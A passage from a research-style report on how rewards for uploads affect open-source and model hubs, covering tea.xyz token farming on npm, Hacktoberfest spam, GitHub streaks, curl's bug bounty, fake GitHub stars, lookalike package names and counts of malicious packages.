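| Credit triples uploads and half the inspectors quit | 3,000 | 2 | 100 | 1.93 |
| Credit triples uploads, including malicious ones | 3,000 | 6 | 200 | 5.60 |

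Adding harmless uploads has little effect on its own. Tripling the total this way raises the expected number of malicious uploads missed from 1.6 to 1.87, and that number cannot exceed two because there are only two malicious uploads. The hub would then need 600 inspections to do as well as before, and would do better with more. The number of attackers has a much larger effect on how many malicious uploads are missed.

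Inspectors will not recognise every backdoor they inspect. If they spot only one in ten, the hub misses 1.96 backdoors before credit, 1.99 after uploads triple and 1.94 with 900 inspections. Paying for more inspections of this quality would be close to a waste of money, and better detection tools would help more.

The ranking of uploads also matters, because a missed malicious upload does no harm until somebody installs it. Suppose users make 30,000 downloads a week, spread evenly across all uploads. Before credit is introduced, each upload gets 30 downloads, and users download missed malicious files 48 times. After uploads triple, each gets only ten downloads, and the figure falls to about 19. Filler would then protect users by making malicious models harder to find, though it would hide good models too. But if an attacker uses fake popularity to get a malicious file onto the first page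 of results, and it receives 3,000 downloads, that file is downloaded more than all the other missed malicious files combined.

A hub could respond by inspecting the most popular models instead of a random sample. If 200 models account for 90% of downloads, checking them covers 90% of what users install, however many filler models the hub also hosts. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about scientific conferences. In its simulations, limits on who may submit saved little reviewing time and did not improve the selection of papers. It recommends using an automated check to remove unready papers first, so that experts read a paper in full only when a decision depends on it.

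Review capacity may not stay fixed either. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models a journal to which authors submit only if the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the cost of submitting. Raising the reward from five to ten times the cost therefore lowers the minimum chance of acceptance at which authors will submit from 20% to 10%. The extra papers overload the reviewers, who then judge less accurately, which encourages still more authors to submit. Most reviewers are unpaid, so the journal can't recruit more by raising wages.

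This cycle fits contests and merged code better than ordinary uploads, since a hub accepts nearly everything and uploaders face little risk of rejection. It may fit well where maintainers read proposed changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes how AI tools can benefit contributors while shifting the work of checking onto reviewers and maintainers. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, adds that reviewers may withdraw. In his model of research, when work becomes easier to produce, weak work is harder to tell from strong work. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak work, and some stop volunteering because their time achieves less. If reviewers could observe quality directly, easier production would not cause this harm and might increase both reviewing and verified knowledge.

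### Why credit might help, or not matter

Credit can go to people who check models as well as to those who release them. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that open weights let outside researchers attack and interpret a model more thoroughly than they could a closed one. Achim cites experiments in which reviewers responded to money and to social incentives. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) describes a journal where authors use credits earned by reviewing to publish. A hub could similarly ask for one inspection per upload, which would bring 3,000 inspections a week in the invented example. But Moreno (2026), in *Peer Review at Capacity*, warns that a crude quota would invite superficial reports, so a count of inspections can be gamed too.

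**Known identities.** To give a mark, a university has to know which student earned it, and being identifiable may deter misconduct. Akerlof expected markets with hidden quality to develop guarantees, licences and brand names. Customers can punish a seller for a bad product by avoiding others under the same brand. Similarly, a contributor with three years of credit under a real name has a reputation to lose, so users have a reason to prefer that person's models to a stranger's. But that preference would also make established accounts more valuable to steal, and a patient attacker could build a good reputation before abusing it.

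**Paid maintenance.** Paying maintainers who now work unpaid could give them time to review changes and fix flaws. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI agents choose and assemble open-source software for users, who then have less contact with maintainers. If maintainers earn returns only through that contact, fewer projects appear and average quality falls, even though AI makes programming more productive. Koren and colleagues conclude that sustaining open source at its present scale requires major changes in how maintainers earn money. Credit could be one such change. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests that tasks whose output can be counted should go to different people from tasks whose output can't. For instance, contributors who release models could receive credit, while maintainers who check them receive a fixed salary. The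 benefit would depend on the money reaching maintenance, and most current schemes reward new work.

**Attackers who need no credit.** Someone who wants to steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or spy on a company gains little from a course mark. Attackers will presumably keep uploading as long as the likely gain outweighs the effort, expense and risk of getting caught, and contribution credit may barely change any of these. In the invented example, the number of malicious uploads would stay at two, and credit could make only a small difference by diluting them among more uploads. This prediction is least convincing for token schemes, which may pay anonymous accounts directly. It also assumes that credit does not help attackers indirectly, through crowded rankings or fake popularity.

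### Predictions that evidence could test

These arguments lead to different expectations about what should happen when a scheme starts, changes or ends:

1. **Volume.** If credit changes behaviour, uploads should rise when a scheme starts and fall when it ends, compared with similar hubs or universities that have no scheme. If contributors would have released their work anyway, there should be little difference.
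2. **Care.** Where only releases earn credit, the same contributors should document and check each release less than they did before. Where care also earns credit, or the two tasks help each other, they should not. Comparing averages across the whole hub would confuse this effect with the arrival of newcomers.
3. **Targets.** After downloads start to earn credit, they should become a worse guide to real use, such as the number of working projects that depend on a model. Fake popularity should grow fastest in whichever count earns the credit, and where accounts are cheapest to create.
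4. **Review.** If uploads outgrow inspections, reviewers should take longer and miss more. If credit pays for skilled checking or maintenance, they should find and fix flaws sooner.
5. **Identity.** Verified contributors should upload fewer malicious files than anonymous ones. Attackers who adapt should put more effort into stealing or slowly earning trusted accounts.
6. **Attackers' motives.** If attackers respond to credit, malicious uploads should increase after a scheme begins, especially one that pays in money or tokens. If they have their own motives, the number should follow the value of what they can steal, and the start and end dates of reward schemes should make no visible difference.

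## What happened when rewards were introduced, changed or withdrawn

A reward that starts, changes or ends on a known date creates a natural experiment, a chance to test the predictions above without setting up a trial. Other changes at the same time may make the reward's effect hard to isolate. The best-documented cases come from ordinary software rather than AI models, and the rewards range from cryptocurrency to a number on a profile page.

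### tea.xyz and token farming

Max Howell wrote Homebrew, a widely used tool for installing open-source software, and made no money from it. In 2022 he and Timothy Lewis launched tea.xyz, which promised to pay maintainers in a new cryptocurrency. According to *What happened to tea* (2026), the company raised about $17 million from investors. Maintainers claimed a package by adding a small file, tea.yaml, with the address of the crypto wallet to pay.

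The payment depended on a score called teaRank, which the founders modelled on PageRank. The exact formula is secret, but *Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025) describes the main parts from tea's documentation. A package scores higher when more packages depend on it, directly or indirectly, and the protocol distributes tokens daily in proportion to the score. Without a reward, the number of dependents is a fair sign of usefulness, since developers normally add a dependency because they need it. But publishing a package on npm is free and adding a dependency takes one line of text, so people seeking the reward can easily create more dependents.

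tea's founders expected abuse. The score uses a logarithmic scale, and a package can pass only part of its influence to the packages it depends on. tea also monitors sudden growth in the number of dependents. None of these measures made it much harder to publish one more package.

In February 2024 tea opened a public trial in which people earned points that would later convert to tokens. Some participants immediately sent pull requests to projects they didn't own, asking the maintainers to add a tea.yaml file with the participant's wallet address. Others published filler packages. At the start of that year about 1,500 packages were published to npm on an ordinary business day. The daily number began to climb in February and peaked at over 48,000 on 8 April, according to Phylum's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024).

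That April, Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 10000 packages to reward themselves with tea tokens* described about 15,000 filler packages, 13,995 of them from one developer with several accounts. The packages contained small amounts of code copied from real projects. The developer told Sonatype that the aim was to get a package to the top of search results, and admitted having earned nothing from tea. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, also had a surge of empty packages. *The Implications of Crypto Rewards on RubyGems.org* (Mensfeld, 2024) linked that surge to an apparent attempt to manipulate the tea protocol.

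The evidence that tea caused the surge is strong. Uploads rose on more than one registry when the trial opened, and the filler packages either contained a tea.yaml file or depended on packages that did. Neither npm's normal growth nor the ease of writing code with AI would explain the wallet addresses. The motives of individual uploaders are less certain, and Wyss and colleagues allow that some packages may have been stress tests of the protocol.

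The size of the surge is much harder to establish. Phylum sorted by hand a random sample of 900 of the roughly 890,000 new packages published over six months, and estimated that between 613,000 and 667,000 of the new packages were tea spam. Wyss and colleagues searched a March 2025 copy of npm, containing nearly 3.9 million packages, and found 207,101 that were probably spam. They counted only packages that they could connect to a registered package or its author, while Phylum also used signs such as random names and implausible lists of dependencies. This difference in method may explain part of the large gap between the two figures.

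Wyss and colleagues also found that 98.6% of the packages registered directly with tea were probably spam. This is an upper estimate, because their filter would also flag an honest beginner who published a package in 2024, registered it and found few users. Once they removed the suspected spam, releases of the remaining tea-related packages showed no spike in early 2024, so there is no sign that the scheme produced a surge in useful new software. It might still have encouraged maintainers of existing packages to keep going, but few important packages were registered. Only seven had more than 100,000 downloads a week.

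Amazon's security researchers introduced a new detection rule for npm in October 2025, and by 12 November they had reported over 150,000 packages linked to tea (AWS, *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*). Many of the packages depended on one another in loops, so they raised each other's scores. Anyone who installed one could have received many other useless packages with it.

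AWS misleadingly presents this as exponential growth from Sonatype's 15,000. The count rose in November 2025 largely because someone searched for the packages. Sonatype had mostly counted the output of two developers, and Phylum's estimate from August 2024 was already four times AWS's figure. Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, says that his company, Socket, had tracked the same activity for nearly two years.

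npm's response sped up. In 2024 npm removed spam more slowly than people published it, and in March 2025 almost 94% of the packages that Wyss and colleagues suspected were still online. In November the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, took an average of 30 minutes to give each package that Amazon found an identifier in its database of malicious packages, and npm then took the packages down. RubyGems had earlier tightened its limits on publishing and blocked the accounts responsible.

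**Was it an attack?** AWS calls the packages malicious and token farming a "new attack vector", but also says the packages contained no overtly malicious code. The public record for one of them, OSV's *MAL-2025-180372* (2025), is headed "Malicious code", although the code it describes only publishes more filler. Some press reports went further and described a worm, which is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another, as in SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*.

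Burckhardt rejects that label. The publishing script did not run on installation; somebody had to run it by hand. The packages came from about a dozen accounts created for the purpose, and there was no sign that the script had spread to anyone else's computer. He considers the packages a nuisance for registries but not a security threat to developers. Wyss and colleagues also observed no directly malicious code, but they suggest that the scheme may amount to cryptocurrency fraud.

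Burckhardt has the better argument as far as users are concerned. The victims were the registries, which paid for storage and cleanup, and honest participants in tea, who had to share rewards with the farmers. But the label could mislead researchers who study incentives. If they counted entries in the malicious-package database, they would see a huge jump in November 2025 and might conclude that token rewards attract malware, when the jump consists of filler.

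The spam packages could cause harm even if they contained no malware. Phylum found a package whose npm page listed a popular library as its only dependency, but whose files fetched a spam package, so a developer could receive spam without choosing it. Phylum also warned that attackers could go unnoticed among the spam, and that AI models trained on it would produce worse output. It gave no example of either happening.

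According to Socket's *tea xyz spam plagues npm and rubygems package registries*, Howell called the spam pull requests "disgusting and counter productive" in early 2024 and promised to make automated spamming harder. In November 2025 the company halted rewards for the affected period and promised new anti-spam rules. It made only a handful of further changes to the protocol's main public code before trading in the token officially began on 4 June 2026. The price fell 75% in the first hour, and a week later it was 86% below what buyers had paid in a public sale in September 2025. Some trial participants who had verified their identity said they were not eligible for the free tokens they had worked towards.

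People thus published hundreds of thousands of packages for points that nobody could yet sell. The halt in November 2025 could have shown whether uploads fell when the rewards stopped, but neither AWS nor *What happened to tea* compares uploads before and after it. Even if uploads fell, npm's mass removal in the same month would make the cause hard to identify.

### Hacktoberfest's T-shirts

Every October the cloud company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest, which encourages people to contribute to open-source projects. In 2020 it offered a T-shirt or a newly planted tree to the first 70,000 people who made four pull requests. Almost any public project on GitHub counted, whether or not its maintainers wanted to take part. On the first day, maintainers of well-known projects received a flood of pull requests proposing pointless changes, such as adding an adjective to a project's description.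 A YouTube video had shown a large audience how easy it was to make a pull request.

Maintainers could disqualify a bad submission by labelling it as spam, but this left the policing to people who gained nothing from the event. Within days, DigitalOcean changed the rules so that contributions counted only if the project had opted in and a maintainer accepted them. The reward stayed the same, but contributors now needed someone else's approval to earn it, as in Open Source Summer.

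The timing and content of the pull requests leave little doubt that the offer of a T-shirt caused the spam. The effect of the opt-in rule is less clear, because the first-day rush would have faded anyway and the bad publicity may have put some people off. The complaints were about maintainers' wasted time. The participants wanted a shirt, and edits as small as changing one adjective were unlikely to be attacks.

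### GitHub's streak counters

Some rewards have no monetary value, such as the counters on GitHub profiles that showed how many days in a row a developer had contributed and their longest streak so far. GitHub removed both counters without warning on 19 May 2016. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, used the change to study 433,138 developers. They reconstructed each developer's daily streaks from more than 290 million contributions, adjusting for time zones.

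Long streaks became rarer after the change. Moldon and colleagues found that, among streaks that lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 went on to exceed 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in the same weeks of 2017. Developers on streaks of 60 days or more also made exactly one contribution on 36% of days in the year before the change, compared with 32% in the year after. Before the change, the share was over 40% towards the end of a streak, which suggests that people were doing the minimum to keep their streaks going.

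The counters' effect also seems to have spread between friends. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had ever managed an eight-day streak had a mutual contact who had also managed one, compared with 26.5% a year later. Part of that fall reflects the smaller number of people with streaks, but when the researchers shuffled the streaks at random among developers, the figure fell only from 17.9% to 14.0%.

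The evidence for an effect on weekend work is less convincing. The estimated drop in the share of work done at weekends was almost ten percentage points with one week of data on each side of the change, but only 2.4 points with three weeks. Over a full year, the weekend share of all contributions fell by 0.09 points. In a check that repeated the test with false dates, no earlier week in 2016 gave as large a drop as the real one, but some weeks in September and October did.

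GitHub also redesigned other parts of the profile page that day and kept the calendar of daily activity, so the study doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of removing the counters. Some developers who had publicly set out to code for 100 days gave up, while others carried on without a counter and stopped almost exactly at 100. Developers in China kept up their streaks better than those in Western countries, which the paper tentatively attributes to longer working hours.

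Moldon and colleagues think that contributions made only to extend a streak were unlikely to be useful, but they measured when and how often people contributed, not the quality of their code. Their evidence supports the view that a public number with no money attached can change what people upload, though much less than tea did. Making a small change each day to keep a streak going is also quite different from publishing large numbers of empty packages.

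### curl's bug bounty

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, through HackerOne, a site that manages such bug bounties. By the time it stopped, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. An earlier tally in Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* gives 477 reports, about six a month, of which 73 were real.

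AI then made it easy to write a report that looked like the work of an expert. In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, and fewer than one in twenty were real. The project first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. The news site LWN describes how banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked only to some degree.

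Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, and curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. But Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports, and HackerOne's figures show that the number they received stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Money alone therefore did not cause curl's increase, although it may have done so in combination with whatever made curl a favourite target.

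When the project stopped paying for reports, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent but that some poor AI-written ones still arrived. GitHub was awkward for handling confidential reports, so on 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying. This unplanned return helps to separate the effect of ending payments from the effect of changing sites.

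| Period | Payment | Site | Number of reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About six a month on average | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Lower | – |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

Together, the spring figures in Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) imply that the project was confirming roughly six times as many flaws a month as in 2025, while paying nothing for reports. When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Almost every report still involved AI, but the AI had improved, so the increase doesn't show that ending the bounty drove out the bad reporters and left the good ones.

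Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Git and many other projects told him that they had seen the same trend, which supports his explanation. His poll was informal, but the end of curl's bounty can hardly have improved the reports that Firefox received. Ending the bounty may still have kept some bad reports away from curl, but too few to notice alongside such a large change in the tools. People who find a flaw in curl also still get a reward in the form of public credit, which can help a career in security.

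The maintainers' workload did not fall when the reports improved, because a correct report needs a patch, an investigation of the flaw's history and a public advisory, while a false one only has to be disproved. By late spring the project was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. In October they were preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities in one release, including only the third since 2021 that they rated as high severity. Stenberg also announced that, from 26 October, people would have to report less serious flaws in public.

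At curl, good submissions used up the reviewers' time as much as weak ones did. Bergstrom and Gross, by contrast, assume in their model of overloaded journals that extra submissions are a problem because many of them are weak. Users benefited from curl's fixes only if they installed them, and attackers could use the same tools as the submitters to look for unrepaired flaws.

### Payments for security work

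curl's bug bounty was a success until AI made false reports easy to produce. About one report in seven was real, and the project paid only for those. Other programmes pay maintainers themselves to make their software safer.

GitHub announced its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024. Each selected project receives $10,000, and its maintainers take a three-week security course with help from experts. In August 2025 GitHub reported that maintainers of the first 71 projects had fixed more than 1,100 flaws that its code scanner had found, published over 50 new vulnerability notices and dealt with 176 leaked passwords or access keys.

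These are useful repairs to widely used software, but GitHub gave no figures for similar projects outside the fund. Maintainers who apply for security training probably care about security already and might have fixed some of the flaws anyway. A project that turns on a scanner for the first time will also find a backlog of flaws, whether or not anyone pays it. Because the fund provided money, training and tools together, the results do not show which of them mattered. The fund admits projects in rounds, so GitHub could compare projects in an early round with those accepted for a later round that had not yet started.

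Tidelift, which pays maintainers to follow agreed security and maintenance practices, compared paid and unpaid maintainers in its 2024 survey. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely to carry out important practices of this kind. However, companies tend to pay for software that is already popular and well run, and the maintainers were describing their own work to a company with a commercial interest in promoting such payments. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that payment and good practice are correlated than that one causes the other.

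Since 2023, PyPI has paid a safety and security engineer a salary with money from Amazon's cloud business. The engineer built a quarantine that lets administrators stop people from installing a suspicious project while they investigate it. In the first few months, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and removed nearly all of them. PyPI would have removed most of these anyway, so the benefit is that nobody could install them in the hours or days before they were removed. The salaried role resembles what Holmstrom and Milgrom advise, which is to separate checking from work that is easy to count.

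Experts can also work directly on a project. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week examining curl's code, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI. According to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the engineer listed 22 issues, one of which the maintainers had by then confirmed as a vulnerability, compared with the eighteen they had waiting for the next release. But 22 issues from one known person are easier to handle than the same number of reports from strangers.

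None of these programmes has produced the kind of filler that tea did. They are smaller, they choose whom to pay, and a maintainer gains little by inventing flaws in their own project. They have also received less scrutiny than tea, since most of the published results come from the organisations that run them.

### Volume, quality and intent

The number of submissions changed most where making one more took almost no effort and nobody had to approve it. The size of the reward mattered much less. The promise of tokens that might someday have a price changed the number of npm packages far more than curl's real money changed the number of bug reports at similar projects. This suggests that a small course mark for every upload could still have a large effect on a model hub. The effect would probably be smaller than on npm, because even a trivial derivative model takes longer to make and upload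 than an empty package.

Withdrawing a reward does not reliably undo its effects. Streaks on GitHub declined after the streak counters were removed, but reports to curl doubled after payments for them ended, because flaws had become easier to find at the same time. AI will make any new scheme for crediting open models hard to evaluate for the same reason. Uploads would probably rise over the next few years even without the scheme, so evaluators who simply compared uploads before and after it began would wrongly credit or blame it for that growth.

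Average quality at npm fell mainly because of extra accounts. Of the 5,442 accounts behind the suspected tea spam, only 30 had also published tea-related packages that looked legitimate. Some spammers may have kept a separate account for their real work, but the figure is not evidence that ordinary maintainers abandoned careful work for filler. The two-task model predicts that credit makes existing contributors less careful, but this is still untested.

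The people farming tea's rewards wanted tokens, and although they had automated publishing, many accounts and nearly two years, their packages apparently attacked nobody's computer. This is evidence against the simplest fear, that rewarding uploads turns people into attackers. It is weaker evidence about people who already have reasons to attack, because almost nobody installed the filler packages, so they would have been a poor way to reach victims. A better test would count password-stealing packages on npm in the months before and after February 2024, excluding everything connected with tea, and compare them with counts from the same months on a registry that tea did not cover.

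## Measurements of fake popularity and lookalike names in software

People also fake popularity and copy trusted names on sites that don't pay them for it. Several research teams have measured this across all of GitHub, npm or PyPI.

### Fake stars on GitHub

A GitHub star is part bookmark and part "like", and many developers check star counts when they choose software. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) found sellers charging between ten cents and two dollars a star in July 2024, as they report in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. The cheapest order of 50 stars cost about $6.

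The newest version of their study, published in 2026, covers July 2019 to December 2024, when GitHub users gave 326 million stars. The researchers' program, StarScout, looks for two patterns. In the first, an account stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. In the second, a group of at least 50 accounts targets at least ten repositories, each of which gets stars from 25 or more of the accounts within 30 days. A seller who promises quick delivery will find it hard to avoid both patterns.

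StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, just under 2% of the total, up from 4.5 million in an earlier version of the paper. Many went to repositories whose owners hadn't bought any, because fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. To find the likely buyers, the researchers kept only repositories that had a month with more than 50 suspected fake stars, where these made up over half of that month's new stars. Suspected fake stars also had to make up over a tenth of all the repository's stars. This left 18,617 repositories, with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from 301,000 accounts.

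To estimate how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues tested it on a network of accounts that security researchers had already caught promoting malware. It found 81% of the network's 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. False alarms are harder to measure because outsiders can't tell for certain whether a star is fake, so the researchers checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. Of the 18,617 repositories, 90% had gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. The figures for accounts were 57% and 4%. This is strong evidence that most of the flagged repositories had something wrong with them, but weaker evidence about the accounts.

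*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a later study of software for building teams of AI agents, had the same difficulty. It flagged stars from new accounts or accounts with empty profiles, and stars given in any hour when a repository gained 50 or more. In one project the flagged stars came mostly around its launch, and the study says that either bots or real enthusiasm could produce such bursts.

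### What the fake stars promoted

Fake-star campaigns became far more common in 2024. That July, they promoted one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars. Of the 18,617 repositories promoted by such campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days.

He and colleagues conclude that most of the repositories existed to spread malware by tricking visitors into downloading it. This is plausible, but the evidence for the deleted repositories is indirect, because the public archive keeps their names and activity but not their files. The names often advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency trading bots, so GitHub could have removed some of the repositories for copyright infringement. The researchers point out that surviving repositories with similar names did contain malware.

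In a random sample of 299 surviving repositories that had neither reached GitHub's trending page nor been linked to a package, 31% were spam or phishing. Among all the surviving repositories the researchers read, AI projects were the largest group that seemed legitimate, at about 17%. Many of these held the code for academic papers or start-up products. One malicious repository looked like an ordinary machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware, so a hub that inspected it only on the day of upload would have missed the link.

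Few of the promoted repositories reached the places where developers usually look. Only 78 appeared on the trending page, although the records cover just five programming languages. Another 229 had links to software packages, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. The security company Socket added StarScout's findings to its product, which raised alerts for 283 of two million customer software inventories. Attackers who buy stars seem mostly to want visitors to download a file straight from the page, so a package registry is not much use to them. A model hub might suit them better, since its users download files that way.

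### What bought popularity achieves

He and colleagues also tracked the same repositories from month to month to estimate whether fake stars attract real ones. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but slightly fewer from then on. Fake stars therefore seemed to attract real ones for less than two months, and about a fifth as strongly as real stars did.

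These are correlations. A maintainer who buys stars may also neglect the project, which would drive people away even if the stars had no effect. A two-month boost is of little value to a start-up, but it is more than long enough for a malware page that lasts ten days.

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested by experiment whether extra GitHub stars bring a software package more downloads and developer activity. In May 2023 they took 622 new Python packages with public GitHub repositories and chose 100 at random to promote. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25. The median repository gained 19 stars where only acquaintances were asked and 69 where the researchers also bought stars. Over the next few months, neither group had detectably more downloads or activity from other developers than the unpromoted packages.

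A second experiment used a script to download 4,814 PyPI packages 100 times each and compared them with 19,102 left alone. The higher counts did not lead other people to download the packages more. If anything, the promoted packages grew very slightly more slowly afterwards.

Both results are evidence against the idea that any faked number brings in users, but the faked increases were small. Download counts also vary so much that the second experiment could not rule out an average increase of as much as 73%. Shen and Sood add that an attacker may need only one organisation to install a bad package, an effect that almost no experiment could detect. They also suggest that AI coding agents, which may choose packages with little human oversight, could be easier to influence than the developers in their study.

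Projects can also attract attention without paying for it. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) describes repository owners who automate trivial changes so that their projects look active and rank higher when people sort by latest update. Others fill their project descriptions with popular search terms. On PyPI, a publisher can link a package to somebody else's well-known repository to benefit from its reputation.

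This borrowing affects SourceRank, a score that combines 18 measures of a package's popularity and quality. *SourceBroken* (2025) found that a false link could raise five of the 18. In a set of 122,398 PyPI packages, the score could not reliably separate malicious packages from harmless ones. The study found false links in 7.0% of cases in this set and 4.2% in an older benchmark. It interprets the difference as a sign of growth, but the difference may only reflect how the two collections were put together. These findings matter for credit schemes because a university that distrusted stars might well turn to a combined score, which would not help much if one false link could raise several of its measures.

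### Lookalike names

Researchers now study typosquatting as part of a wider practice called package confusion. A lookalike name may differ from the original by two swapped letters, a different word order (as with python-nmap and nmap-python), or a word with a similar meaning.

The oldest detectors of lookalike names count how many single-character changes would turn one name into another. This catches spelling mistakes but misses reordered words and synonyms. Newer detectors convert each name into a list of numbers, so that names with related spellings or meanings have similar lists. They usually compare little-used packages only with popular ones, because attackers gain little by imitating a package few people use.

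False alarms are common because honest developers also choose similar names. An add-on for the JavaScript library lodash may reasonably have "lodash" in its name, and a package called catplotlib is more likely a joke about the plotting library matplotlib than an attack. Developers publish modified copies of popular packages or move projects to new names. With over four million packages on npm, many names are bound to be similar.

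A detector can do better by looking at metadata, the information published alongside the code. *ConfuGuard* (2025) describes a tool that checks, among other things, whether two packages have different purposes, share a maintainer or have a long history of updates. These checks cut the share of harmless packages that the tool wrongly flagged from 80% to 28%, and added an average of 14 seconds per package. The tool covers seven registries, including Hugging Face, and analysts at a security company have used it to confirm 630 attacks.

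An earlier version of the paper breaks down the first 301 threats that the analysts confirmed. Of these, 63 were malware. Another 230 had deceptive names or descriptions but were not classed as malware. They may have been attacks in preparation, attempts to catch accidental downloads, or names reserved for later use. The analysts counted 1,260 other alerts as false, partly because they had not reviewed many of the doubtful ones. One customer complained that a false alert about its own package had damaged its reputation.

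In the same version, the metadata checks also wrongly cleared 53 of 443 known attacks, or 12%. A publisher can copy a description or invent a version history, although a package's age is harder to fake. ConfuGuard also treats npm and PyPI packages with at least 5,000 downloads a week as trusted, so a bot could get a malicious package onto the trusted list by inflating its downloads. This would weaken the defence even if no developer looked at the download count.

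*AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison of the packages' contents, including their size, files, dependencies and code. The test set contained 2,337 packages that analysts had already sorted, 633 of them as confusing. The new tool found 64% of the confusing packages, compared with 53% for ConfuGuard and 31% for Typomind, which checks only names. The new tool also wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless packages.

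The real gap between the tools may be smaller, because Li and colleagues tuned their own tool on packages from the same collection, and the precision they report for the older tools is inconsistent with their other figures. Even at the rates they report for their own tool, a registry would have a lot of work. If a first check of names picked out 1,000 new packages, ten of them attacks, the tool would catch six of the attacks and also flag about 140 harmless packages.

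Typosquatting may also matter less than it used to. According to ReversingLabs' *RL SSCS Report 2026*, attackers moved in 2025 from simple methods such as lookalike names towards attacking the tools and accounts that developers use to build software.

### How many malicious packages there are

Security companies' totals differ by a factor of thousands. In the table, Sonatype's figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*, JFrog's from daily.dev's *JFrog report recaps a tumultuous year in supply chain security*, and the Databricks figure from EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. The last two rows come from Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration*.

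| Counted by | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | 2025 | New malicious packages on four registries | 454,648 |
| JFrog | 2025 | Unique malicious package instances | 171,592 |
| Databricks | December 2025 to October 2026 | npm packages that a second source confirmed | About 5,400 |
| Phoenix Security | 2025 | Package versions linked to 14 campaigns | 111 |
| Phoenix Security | First half of 2026 | Package versions linked to 37 campaigns | 497 |

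Filler packages probably explain part of the difference. If Sonatype and JFrog counted all the tea.xyz packages that Amazon reported in November 2025, these would make up a third of Sonatype's total for the year and almost nine-tenths of JFrog's. They might also explain why estimates of growth differ. JFrog found a 451% rise in malicious npm packages in 2025, while ReversingLabs found a 73% rise across open-source packages, according to Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* (2026).

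Detection errors can also inflate a total. Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, put the false positive rate of existing PyPI malware detectors at 15% to 30%. Because harmless packages far outnumber malicious ones, a company that counted every alert would count many harmless packages. Databricks avoided most of this problem by counting a package only after a public advisory, another company's report, a removal by the registry or an analyst's review.

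Its study also began just after the big tea.xyz wave, yet its monthly totals still varied fifteenfold. A single campaign produced 78% of the malicious versions in August 2026. When the researchers counted each campaign once, regardless of size, the number of campaigns stayed steady relative to all publishing on npm. An analyst who compared raw totals before and after a reward scheme could easily mistake one large campaign for an effect of the scheme.

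Phoenix Security found 2.6 times as many campaigns in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, which differs from the steady pace Databricks found. Both results may be right, since nearly all of the Databricks data comes from 2026 and would not show a jump at the start of that year. Databricks also counted several hundred new publisher accounts a month, while Phoenix Security counted only the few dozen campaigns it had identified.

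The number of malicious packages is a poor guide to the harm they do. In the Databricks study, 7% of the malicious packages were legitimate ones that attackers had taken over, and these accounted for more than 99% of recorded downloads. Their true share of victims is probably lower, because the researchers used monthly downloads, which can include people who installed a clean version before or after the attack. Even so, packages that attackers created themselves, including lookalikes, reached very few people by comparison. A reward scheme that doubled the number of new malicious packages might do less damage than one that helped an attacker take over a single popular project.

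### Why people do it

Fake stars and malicious packages have both increased while governments and companies have been setting up new rewards for open-source work, but the timing alone doesn't show that the rewards caused the increase. Fake-star campaigns took off in the same year as tea.xyz's public trial, but tea based its score on which packages used which, and the names of the starred repositories suggest that their owners were trying to attract people looking for free software.

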